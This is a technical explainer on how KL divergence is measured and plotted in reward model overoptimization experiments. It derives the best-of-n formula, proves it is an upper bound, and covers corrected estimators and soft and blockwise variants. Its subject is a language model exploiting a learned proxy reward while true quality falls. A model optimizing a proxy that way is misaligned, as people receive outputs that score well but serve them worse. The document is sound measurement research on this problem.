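# Measuring KL divergence as the optimization axis in reward overoptimization experiments

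## What the KL axis measures in an overoptimization experiment

In reward model overoptimization, a language model trained to score well on a learned measure of quality keeps scoring higher while the quality itself levels off or falls. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, train a reward model on human preference data, then optimize the language model against the reward model. A reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, that number is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimization pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model rates higher than people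 would.

Researchers study overoptimization by plotting quality against how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, shown on the horizontal axis. Researchers use this axis to judge, for example, how soon quality peaks and which optimization method overshoots faster, so it matters which number they plot and how they calculate it.

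### The gold and proxy design

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, plotted an early version of the curve using human judgments. They trained several policies (the reinforcement learning term for models that choose outputs) to summarize Reddit posts, each optimized to a different degree, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Human labels are expensive, though, and fitting a curve takes many of them because neighboring points differ only slightly.

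Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a second reward model play the human. Their procedure became the template for the field:

1. The reference policy, meaning the model before optimization, writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. A large, fixed gold reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.
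3. A separate reward model, the proxy, trains on those labels.
4. An optimizer pushes the policy toward high proxy reward without any access to the gold scores.
5. The researchers score the optimized policy's responses with the gold model at many points along the way, and plot that gold reward against distance from the reference policy.

The gold peak is the point on the KL axis where gold reward is highest. The two most common optimizers in this literature are best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. RL changes the policy's weights, usually through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates toward higher reward.

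Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they barely beat chance. They generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons and held out 10% for validation. They labeled the comparisons deterministically, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, however small the margin. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a comparison of policy sizes. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

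Many RL setups subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in all their RL experiments except the ones that vary it, so in most of their runs they measured KL but did not directly control it. PPO restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting point, but the axis shows the KL between the current policy and the starting point.

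Later groups recreated the design with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) added a condition with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much larger gold model and replaced RL with exponential tilting. This method reweights the reference policy's responses by exp(β × proxy reward), which gives the exact solution to the problem that KL-penalized RL approximates. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two gold models and checked them against judges from an unrelated model family.

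| Study | Gold reward model | Proxies | Comparisons | Largest n | Other optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 100,000 | 60,000 | PPO |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M to 1.3B | 46,000 | 12,500 | PPO |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 0.6B to 4B | up to 300,000 | 8,192 | exponential tilting |
| Wang and colleagues | two of 8B, averaged | 1B to 1.7B | up to 80,000 | 256 | RL with a KL penalty |

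A gold model is still a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble humans.

### Why plot a distance at all

Distance from the reference policy provides a common horizontal axis for runs that can't be compared well by number of training steps. A KL penalty slows the policy, so the same number of steps moves it different distances under different penalties. The distance also depends on model size. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the 6B policy had moved less than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. Coste and colleagues had to double the training length for their largest proxy, from 3,000 steps to 6,000, because the policy moved more slowly when optimized against it. Best-of-n has no training steps and varies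 only n.

A more substantive reason is that the proxy learned from a particular range of responses, and its scores shouldn't be expected to hold up far outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for penalizing KL during training; the other is that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. On that view, the axis shows roughly how far optimization has moved the policy's responses from those the proxy learned from. How closely KL tracks that distance is an empirical question.

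### KL worked out in nats

Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimized policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability under the reference policy. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible response. Suppose there are only two, "yes" and "no". The reference policy picks each half the time, and after optimization the policy picks "yes" with probability 0.9. The KL is

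0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

KL computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the reference policy says "yes" half the time and the policy always says it, the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand tries, the KL is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. If the reference policy produces that response only once in about 22,000 tries, the KL is 10 nats. Small numbers on this axis can therefore represent large changes in behavior.

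KL is not symmetric, so its direction needs stating. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.368. If the optimized policy always says "yes", the swapped KL is infinite, because the reference policy still says "no" half the time and the optimized one never does. Overoptimization studies put the optimized policy first, as above, so the expectation is over the optimized policy's responses. KL then stays finite if the optimized policy stops giving a response altogether, but becomes infinite if it gives one that the reference policy never would.

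Many plots show the square root, d = √KL, or stretch the KL axis to the same effect, because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes. Moving the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and moving it to 0.7 gives 0.082. Doubling the shift therefore roughly quadruples the KL, while d only roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29. Gao and colleagues justify the choice by citing *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which found that reward was approximately linear in √KL. Like KL, d is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

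### From one prompt to many, and from responses to tokens

A real policy answers thousands of different prompts, each with its own KL. The plotted value is the average over prompts, which is also how Aouad and colleagues write their optimization budget. This average doesn't show how much KL varies between prompts. A policy that moves 2 nats on every prompt is plotted at the same point as one that moves 4 nats on half of them and none on the rest. Because d is the square root of the average, it is about 1.41 for both policies. Averaging the square roots instead would give 1.41 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

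Within a prompt, the responses are long strings, and a language model produces them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping where it stops. A logarithm turns that product into a sum, and so the sequence-level KL, the divergence between distributions over whole responses, splits into a sum over tokens:

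KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} Σ_t KL( π(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t) ).

Here y_<t is the prompt together with the text written before position t. The formula adds up the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a response written by the optimized policy, then averages over responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states the same identity as a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the probability that the optimized policy writes it. For example, in a response made of two yes/no tokens, the policy might raise the probability of "yes" on the first token from 0.5 to 0.9, as before. If it shifts the second token the same way after a "yes" and leaves it alone after a "no", the second token's divergence is weighted by 0.9, and the total is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.70 nats.

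Since the terms add up and none is negative, longer responses can accumulate more KL. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one group of RL policies went from 218 tokens per response to 847. At a hypothetical constant rate of 0.05 nats per token, that growth alone would raise the KL from about 11 nats to about 42, without any increase in per-token divergence.

The identity does not make the exact value computable, because there are too many prefixes. Comparing the models at any one prefix is easy, since both output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^225 strings of 48 tokens, roughly the length limit on the summaries in the Reddit experiment, and without a limit the set of strings is infinite. Amini and colleagues point out that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple language models, but that nobody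 should expect one for neural networks.

### A formula for best-of-n, samples for RL

For a trained policy, KL can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy, computing each one's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. Amini and colleagues show that this average is correct in expectation but noisy, and that it can be negative, which the true KL never is. In the yes/no example, a single sample gives +0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 otherwise, while the true KL is 0.368. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold-reward study, estimates the KL of its trained policies by sampling. Gao and colleagues plot KL for their PPO runs without naming an estimator.

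The KL for best-of-n can't be measured the same way, because there is no second network to query. The probability that best-of-n returns a given response depends on how the proxy ranks that response against all the others the reference policy could have written. Experimenters instead use the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which depends only on n. Stiennon and colleagues gave it in a footnote, and Gao and colleagues adopted it. At n = 256 it gives about 4.5 nats. Wang and colleagues present this figure as a maximum, because the formula is an upper bound on the KL.

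Best-of-n and RL curves therefore plot different quantities on what looks like the same axis. The best-of-n value has no sampling noise and is identical for every prompt and every proxy, but it can exceed the true divergence. The RL value is an estimate of the actual divergence, subject to the estimator's noise and bias. The ranges also differ. Each additional nat of best-of-n requires about 2.7 times as many samples, and Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats by the formula, after roughly 700 GPU-hours of generating and scoring. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, and they cut off the plots of those that went further. They warn in a caption that the two scales differ because both the algorithms and the KL calculations differ. Either difference can produce a horizontal gap between a best-of-n curve and an RL curve.

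## Proof that the best-of-n formula is an upper bound

### How a footnote became the standard axis

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula log n − (n−1)/n in a 2020 footnote without deriving it. They needed it for one comparison, between best-of-n and PPO matched on average reward. Labelers judged the summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved farther from the starting model. They ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048, where the formula gives 6.6 nats.

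Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, two of the researchers behind the later scaling-law experiments, explained the formula in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post. A sampler that kept drawing responses until one landed in the top 1/n of the reference policy's distribution would make every response in that fraction n times as likely, so its KL would be exactly log n. For large n, the best-of-n winner lands in the top 1/n only about 63% of the time, so best-of-n shifts the distribution somewhat less. The exact formula subtracts (n−1)/n from log n, a reduction of close to 1 nat when n is large.

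According to the post, the formula is exact as long as the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. Language models never meet this condition, because their responses are strings of tokens and every string a model can write has some positive probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists six works that use the formula as an equality anyway, including the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues. The paper then disproves the equality and proves that the formula is an upper bound.

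### The derivation from ranks

Fix one prompt, and suppose for now that no response ever repeats and no two responses get the same proxy reward.

1. Replace each response's reward with its rank u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher. The median response has u = 0.5, and a response that beats 99% of the others has u = 0.99. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so this substitution leaves its choice unchanged. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1: a tenth of responses fall in the bottom tenth, and so on.
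2. Find the distribution of the winner's rank. The winner has rank at most u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1).
3. Write down the KL between this density and the uniform density, which equals 1 everywhere: ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du.
4. Split the logarithm into log n and (n−1)·log u. The first part integrates to log n. The second is (n−1) times the average of log u under the winner's density, and that average is −1/n. The total is log n − (n−1)/n.

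With n = 2, the density is 2u. Responses near the top become twice as likely, the median response is as likely as before, and those near the bottom are almost never chosen. The KL is log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats. With n = 4, the KL is 0.64 nats.

The proxy reward drops out in step 1, which is why the formula depends only on n.

### Where responses and ranks come apart

Steps 2 to 4 calculate a divergence between distributions over ranks, but the KL axis is meant to show a divergence between distributions over responses. The two divergences are equal if ranks and responses correspond one-to-one.

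That correspondence fails when responses can repeat. A response with probability 0.1 occupies an interval of ranks of length 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The derivation treats positions within the interval as different outcomes, so it counts the winner's tendency to fall near the upper end as part of the divergence. But every position in the interval represents the same text, so the divergence between the response distributions doesn't include that part.

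Ties have the same effect even when the texts differ. Suppose the reward is a pass/fail check that 5% of responses pass, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. Best-of-n makes every passing response more likely by the same factor, which can't exceed 20. The KL therefore never exceeds log 20, or 3.0 nats, no matter how many different responses pass. Reward models that return a real number seldom produce exact ties, so repetition is the more likely problem in gold-reward experiments.

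### The exact probabilities and the theorem

Beirami and colleagues start from the exact distribution of best-of-n. They assume that the reference policy has finitely many possible responses and all rewards are distinct. F(y) is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is π_ref(y), the probability of y under that policy.

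Best-of-n returns y when no draw scores above y and at least one draw is y. The probability that no draw scores above y is F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which every draw scores below y gives

π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where π_n is the best-of-n policy. Take a response with probability 0.1 that beats 80% of the distribution and loses to the top 10%. Best-of-2 returns it with probability 0.9² − 0.8² = 0.17, and best-of-10 with probability 0.24. Best-of-100 almost never returns it, because something better nearly always turns up.

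These probabilities give the true KL for a prompt:

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = Σ_y [F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ] · log( [F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ] / π_ref(y) ).

The sum is infeasible to compute for a real language model, but by the theorem, this KL is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every prompt and every n. The bound therefore also holds for the average over prompts.

The bound is easier to see if we picture both policies as ways of choosing a point on the interval from 0 to 1. We divide the interval into segments, one per response, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, with each segment as long as its response's probability under the reference policy. Drawing a point uniformly at random and taking the response whose segment contains it is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy. Drawing n such points independently and taking the response for the rightmost one is equivalent to best-of-n sampling.

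Both procedures use the same rule for turning a position into a response. The data-processing inequality states that passing two random quantities through the same rule can't increase the KL between them, because the rule can discard information that distinguishes them but can't add any. As derived above, the KL between the two dart positions is log n − (n−1)/n, so the KL between the two response distributions is at most that. It can be smaller because the rule discards the dart's position within its segment.

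The published proof of Beirami and colleagues does the accounting segment by segment. For a segment running from a to b, the loss is

(bⁿ − aⁿ) × (the KL between the winning dart's position within the segment and a uniform position there).

The factor bⁿ − aⁿ is the probability that best-of-n returns that response. Each segment's loss is at least zero, and the losses add up to the gap between the formula and the true KL. For a language model and n of at least 2, every segment has positive length and the winning dart is more likely to land near its right end than its left, so the true KL is strictly below the formula.

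A plot that uses the formula can therefore only err by placing best-of-n too far to the right. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 finding that best-of-n had a lower KL than PPO at equal reward still holds after correction, because the true KL of best-of-n can only be lower than the formula's value.

### Ties and continuous outputs

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended an early version of the theorem, before the conference version appeared in 2025. Beirami and colleagues had called their assumptions fairly non-restrictive, but Mroueh objected to one of them, arguing that reward models do not in practice give every response a different score. Mroueh gave a proof that requires neither distinct rewards nor a finite set of responses.

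The proof replaces the uniform darts with draws from an exponential distribution, the standard model of a random waiting time. It runs in three steps:

1. Some non-decreasing function T turns an exponential draw into a reward with the same distribution as the reference policy's rewards. Because T preserves order, it also turns the largest of n exponential draws into the best-of-n reward. Alfréd Rényi worked out this way of representing ordered samples in 1953.
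2. Data processing applies to T. The KL between the best-of-n reward and an ordinary reward is at most the KL between the largest of n exponential draws and a single one. That last quantity works out to log n − (n−1)/n.
3. Data processing applies again to the step from rewards back to responses. Here Mroueh allows a random rule: given a reward, draw one of the responses that have it. The rule must be the same for best-of-n as for the reference policy.

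Random tie-breaking satisfies the condition in step 3. If several responses share the winning score and the sampler picks one of its tied draws at random, the winner's distribution given its score is the same as under the reference policy. A fixed tie-breaking order, such as alphabetical, also preserves the bound, because it is equivalent to using a finer reward with no ties, to which the theorem of Beirami and colleagues applies directly.

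The exponential and uniform versions are the same argument in different coordinates, since −log(1−u) turns a uniform draw u into an exponential one. Mroueh's proof is more general because the same two applications of the data processing inequality also yield bounds for other divergences and cover models with continuous outputs, such as image diffusion models.

Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact if every output has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. T is then reversible, so both inequalities become equalities. An idealized image generator could meet those conditions. For text, the formula can only be an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how often the reference policy repeats a response.

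### A guarantee that the gap is small

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap from above:

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · exp(−H₂), where H₂ = −log Σ_y π_ref(y)².

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two responses sampled independently from the reference policy for the same prompt are identical, so H₂ is large when such repeats are rare. For a model with K equally likely responses, H₂ is log K.

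The n samples form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each identical with probability exp(−H₂), so the expected number of identical pairs is n(n−1)/2 · exp(−H₂). The right-hand side of the bound is four times that number. The formula is therefore close to the true KL if duplicates are very unlikely among the n samples.

The bound follows from the segment-by-segment account of the loss. Beirami and colleagues show that a response with probability p contributes at most 2n(n−1)·p² to the gap, then sum these bounds over all responses. A looser bound on the gap, 2n(n−1)·δ, depends only on n and δ, the probability of the most likely response. They note that the derivation in the OpenAI post implicitly assumes that n²δ is far below 1.

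For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, and the factor 2n(n−1) is 1,998,000. For the gap to be below 0.01 nats, under 0.2% of the formula's value, exp(−H₂) must be below 0.01/1,998,000, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹. This requires H₂ above 19.1 nats, meaning that fewer than one pair of responses in 200 million is identical.

Long answers may meet that requirement easily. If a 48-token summary spread its randomness evenly and independently over its tokens, 0.4 nats per token would be enough. Short or formulaic answers may not meet it, because a single response with probability above about 1 in 14,000 pushes H₂ below 19.1 nats, however varied the rest of the distribution is.

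The required H₂ also rises with n, by about 1.4 nats for each doubling. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, the same guarantee requires H₂ above 27.3 nats.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the gap between the formula and the true KL. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the true KL for that prompt is zero for every n, but the formula still gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. One such prompt in every hundred adds 0.059 nats to the average gap, about six times the tolerance in the example.

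An experimenter can estimate exp(−H₂) for a prompt by drawing many responses and calculating the fraction of pairs that are identical. Finding no identical pairs means little unless the sample is large. If H₂ were exactly 19.1 nats, the threshold in the example, about 20,000 draws would contain one identical pair on average. Finding none among 1,000 draws is encouraging, but falls far short of establishing that H₂ is above the threshold.

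However, failing the test doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because the bound is very conservative. It counts a duplicate at the bottom of the ranking as much as one at the top, although low-ranked duplicates contribute almost nothing to the gap because best-of-n almost never returns them. For K equally likely responses, a direct calculation gives a gap of about n²/(24K²) when n is large but still well below K. With K at 200 million and n at 1,000, the gap is about a trillionth of a nat, whereas the bound is 0.01. When H₂ falls below about 12.7 nats at n = 1,000, the bound exceeds the formula's own value and is uninformative, since the gap can never be larger than that value.

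### When the gap must grow

The probability of the top-ranked response under the reference policy, ε∞, determines when the formula must become inaccurate. Best-of-n returns this response whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1−ε∞)ⁿ. Once n·ε∞ is well above 1, the draws nearly always include it, so more draws change almost nothing. The true KL levels off at log(1/ε∞), the KL of a policy that always gives the top response, while the formula keeps rising with log n.

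Beirami and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by keeping only the last segment of the ruler, from 1 − ε∞ to 1, and dropping the losses from all the others. With q = 1 − (1−ε∞)ⁿ for the probability of finding the top response, the bound is

gap ≥ q · [log(n·ε∞/q) − (n−1)/n] − (n−1)(1−ε∞)ⁿ · log(1−ε∞).

When n·ε∞ is large, q is nearly 1 and the last term vanishes, which leaves log(n·ε∞) − 1. Beirami and colleagues say this grows like log(n·ε∞), with the −1 absorbed into a lower-order term. It grows without limit, so the formula can overstate the KL by any amount if n is large enough.

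The formula's overestimate of the KL grows gradually with n. For a top response with probability 1 in 1,000, the proven lower bound on the gap between the formula and the true KL is only 0.03 nats at n = 1,000, when best-of-n already finds the response 63% of the time. At n = 10,000 the gap is 1.3 nats. At n = 60,000 the formula gives 10.0 nats, while the true KL is 6.9.

Unlike the formula, ε∞ depends on the proxy. One proxy might give its highest score to a stock reply that the reference policy writes once in 50 tries. Another might give its highest score to an elaborate answer that the reference policy writes once in a billion tries. At n = 1,000, the first proxy's best-of-n policy has a KL of about 3.9 nats, because it gives the stock reply almost every time. The second proxy's best-of-n policy could have a KL close to 5.9 nats.

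With K equally likely responses, the upper bound guarantees a small gap only when n is well below √K, and the lower bound guarantees a large one only when n is well above K. For a million responses, the two theorems don't establish whether the gap is small or large when n is between roughly 1,000 and a million. Beirami and colleagues therefore also propose an estimator of the KL that uses the probability of the response best-of-n returned.

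### Selecting block by block

Some samplers apply best-of-n to pieces of a response. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ (expected number of blocks) × [log n − (n−1)/n],

where the expectation is over responses that the blockwise sampler writes. The proof uses the fact that sequence-level KL is a sum over successive parts of the response. Each block is a small best-of-n problem of its own, so it can add at most one copy of the formula.

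Sampling a 48-token response in three blocks of 16, with n = 4, has a KL upper bound of 3 × 0.64 = 1.9 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four complete responses. Plotting this sampler with the ordinary formula for n = 4 could place it too far to the left, the opposite of the usual error. The bound also depends on the number of blocks, which rises if optimization makes responses longer, so an experimenter has to measure response lengths to calculate it.

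### Soft best-of-n

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues studied a version of best-of-n that chooses less strictly, in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Soft best-of-n draws n responses with proxy rewards r₁, …, r_n and returns response i with probability

exp(β·r_i) / Σ_j exp(β·r_j).

The parameter β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 the sampler picks one of its draws at random, which reproduces the reference policy and gives a KL of zero. As β grows, the sampler approaches ordinary best-of-n. At n = 1,000, the KL can therefore be anything from zero up to the best-of-n value, depending on β.

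Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the KL from the reference policy using both parameters:

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−β)) ).

Aminian and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, using ranks much like those in the derivation above. The bound follows from a limit on how much the sampler can raise any response's probability. The increase is largest when a response has reward 1 and the other n−1 draws all have reward 0, in which case the sampler picks it with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + n − 1). The response also has n chances to be among the draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−β)). KL is an average of the logarithms of these factors across responses, so it can't exceed the logarithm of this maximum. They state the result for selection by the true reward, but the same reasoning works for any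 reward between 0 and 1, including a proxy.

The bound is exact at β = 0, where it and the KL are both zero. As β grows without limit, the bound approaches log n, which is almost a full nat above the ordinary formula when n is large. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that it is looser there. If β is fixed and n grows, the bound approaches β, so the KL stays below β nats however many samples the experimenter draws, whereas the formula for ordinary best-of-n grows without limit.

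This bound can be far above the true KL, though. At n = 1,000 and β = 5, it gives 4.9 nats. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches exponential tilting, the method Aouad and colleagues used in place of RL. Tilting uniformly distributed ranks with β = 5 gives a KL of only about 0.65 nats. The bound is useful as a guarantee that the sampler hasn't moved too far, but a curve plotted against it would be badly stretched along the KL axis.

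Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bound a different distance, the one between soft best-of-n and the tilted policy it approximates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL of the tilted policy from the soft best-of-n policy is at most

sinh²(β/2) / n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. They also show that no general bound can shrink faster than 1/n. At n = 1,000 and β = 5 the value is 0.037 nats, so the sampler is already a good approximation to tilting. To guarantee 0.01 nats with the same number of samples, β has to stay below about 3.7. At β = 20 the bound is over 100,000 nats and guarantees nothing, which fits the authors' warning that their result does not cover the limit of ordinary best-of-n.

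Soft best-of-n is only 0.037 nats from the tilted policy, but KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Even if the tilted policy's KL from the reference policy is known, adding or subtracting 0.037 doesn't give the KL for soft best-of-n. An experiment that varies the temperature needs to estimate the divergence from the reference policy directly and report β along with n.

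## How far the formula departs from the true KL in computed examples

For a reference policy with only a few possible responses, the true KL of best-of-n is a short sum. Beirami and colleagues begin with a fair coin. The reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward prefers 1. Best-of-n outputs 0 only if all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p).

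The term h(2⁻ⁿ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the KL approaches log 2 (0.69 nats) from below. At n = 10, the KL is already 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40 and continues to grow without limit as n increases.

A pass/fail reward also allows an exact calculation. Suppose a verifier checks solutions to a math problem, 20% of the reference policy's solutions pass, and best-of-n picks at random among the best-scoring draws. It returns a passing solution with probability q = 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Random tie-breaking leaves the relative probabilities of the passing solutions unchanged, and likewise those of the failing ones, so only the split between passing and failing contributes to the divergence:

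KL = q·log(q/0.2) + (1−q)·log[(1−q)/0.8].

At n = 100, at least one passing solution is almost certain, and the KL is log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. Code that keeps the first draw with the top score satisfies the random tie-breaking condition, because the draws are in random order. A rule that prefers the shortest passing solution, for example, selects further among the passing ones, so its KL can exceed 1.61.

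### Plateaus and staircases

Beirami and colleagues next computed the KL for reference policies with L equally likely responses, for L from 10 to 10,000. The true KL follows the formula closely until n is near L, then levels off at log L. For large L, the gap is about 0.04 nats at n = L, 0.31 at n = 3L, and 1.30 at n = 10L. The gap is therefore small for n between √L and L when responses are equally likely, which the general bounds could not establish.

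When responses have unequal probabilities, the true KL can rise in steps as n grows. In one of their examples, the highest-reward response has probability 1 in 10,000, and four others share the rest equally. Best-of-n first concentrates on the best of the four common responses, with a KL near log 4, or 1.39 nats. The KL stays nearly flat until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the rare response, then climbs toward log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. The table gives the exact values in nats for this example and three simpler ones.

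| n | Formula | Fair coin | Verifier, 20% pass | 100 equal responses | Five responses, best one rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 3.57 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.60 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 5.67 |

A second staircase example has 200 responses, and the top three have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Its KL levels off near 2.3 nats and again near 6.9 before rising to 11.5. Beirami and colleagues call both staircases cherry-picked, but the examples matter for the axis because they show that the formula's error isn't a constant offset. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000 in the five-response example, the formula moves a point 2.3 nats to the right, while the true KL rises by 0.4 nats.

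### A corrected estimator

The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only n and ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned. One pass of the reference model over the text gives ε, and the estimate is

K̂(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] · log( [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] / ε ).

The estimator treats the returned response as the best one possible. On the interval from 0 to 1 used in the proof, that response occupies the segment from 1−ε to 1, and the second term is its exact contribution to the KL. The first term is the integral behind the ordinary formula, cut off at 1−ε, which treats every other response as having infinitesimal probability. K̂ is close to the formula's value when ε is far below 1/n, and close to log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives the returned response, when ε is far above 1/n. At n = 100, K̂ is 1.61 nats for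 ε = 0.2, 3.59 for ε = 0.01, and 3.62 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

Beirami and colleagues prove that every value of K̂ lies between zero and the formula, so its average can't overestimate the true KL by more than the formula does. It is only a conjecture that this average is an upper bound on the true KL, though tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support it. The average of a simpler estimator, log([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε), is proven to be an upper bound, but it is almost one nat too high when repeats are rare. An experimenter who needs a guaranteed upper bound can report the smaller of the formula and the true average of the simpler estimator.

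The estimator's variance is high when best-of-n sometimes finds a rare top response and sometimes doesn't. In the five-response staircase at n = 10,000, K̂ is 8.18 nats with probability 0.63 and 1.39 nats otherwise. Its average, 5.68, is very close to the true 5.67, but neither possible value is near it. Averaging 100 values leaves a standard error of about 0.33 nats, and each value takes 10,000 samples. Halving the standard error generally takes four times as many independent values, which contradicts Beirami and colleagues' suggestion that the number needed grows only with log(1/δ) for a target standard error δ. Averaging over many prompts to compute the axis also reduces the noise.

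K̂ corrects for repeated responses but not for tied scores. With the verifier, each individual long solution has a tiny probability, so K̂ returns the formula's 3.62 nats. Using the total probability of all responses that share the winning score, which is 0.2 for passing solutions, gives the correct value of 1.61 nats.

### Gemma on short and long answers

Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimator on a real language model, the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2, sampling at temperature 1. They chose four prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. The prompts ask the model to name the capital of France, turn a sentence into a yes/no question, explain what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy.

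Because the true KL can't be computed here, the formula is best compared with a tighter upper bound, K̂ evaluated at the probability of the top-ranked response. That probability was itself bounded using 100 samples. On the two prompts with predictable answers, including the capital of France, the formula was loose even at n ≈ 20, while the estimator stayed very close to the tighter bound. For example, if the top-ranked answer has probability 0.5, the true KL can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2.05 at n = 20.

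The rewards in these tests make a large gap more likely than in a gold-reward experiment. In the first test, the reward was the response's log-probability under the reference model, so the top-ranked response was the most common one, which makes the plateau as low as possible. The second test rewarded short responses and showed similar trends. A learned reward model might give a higher score to a long and unusual answer, even for a simple question. The tests show that the formula can fail on a real model at small n, but four hand-picked prompts aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

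### Sampling until a threshold

Some samplers draw until a response reaches a reward threshold, instead of fixing n in advance. If a response from the reference policy reaches the threshold with probability w, the KL is exactly log(1/w), by the same reasoning as for the top-1/n sampler in the OpenAI post. For the 20% verifier, this is log 5, which the best-of-n KL approaches as n grows.

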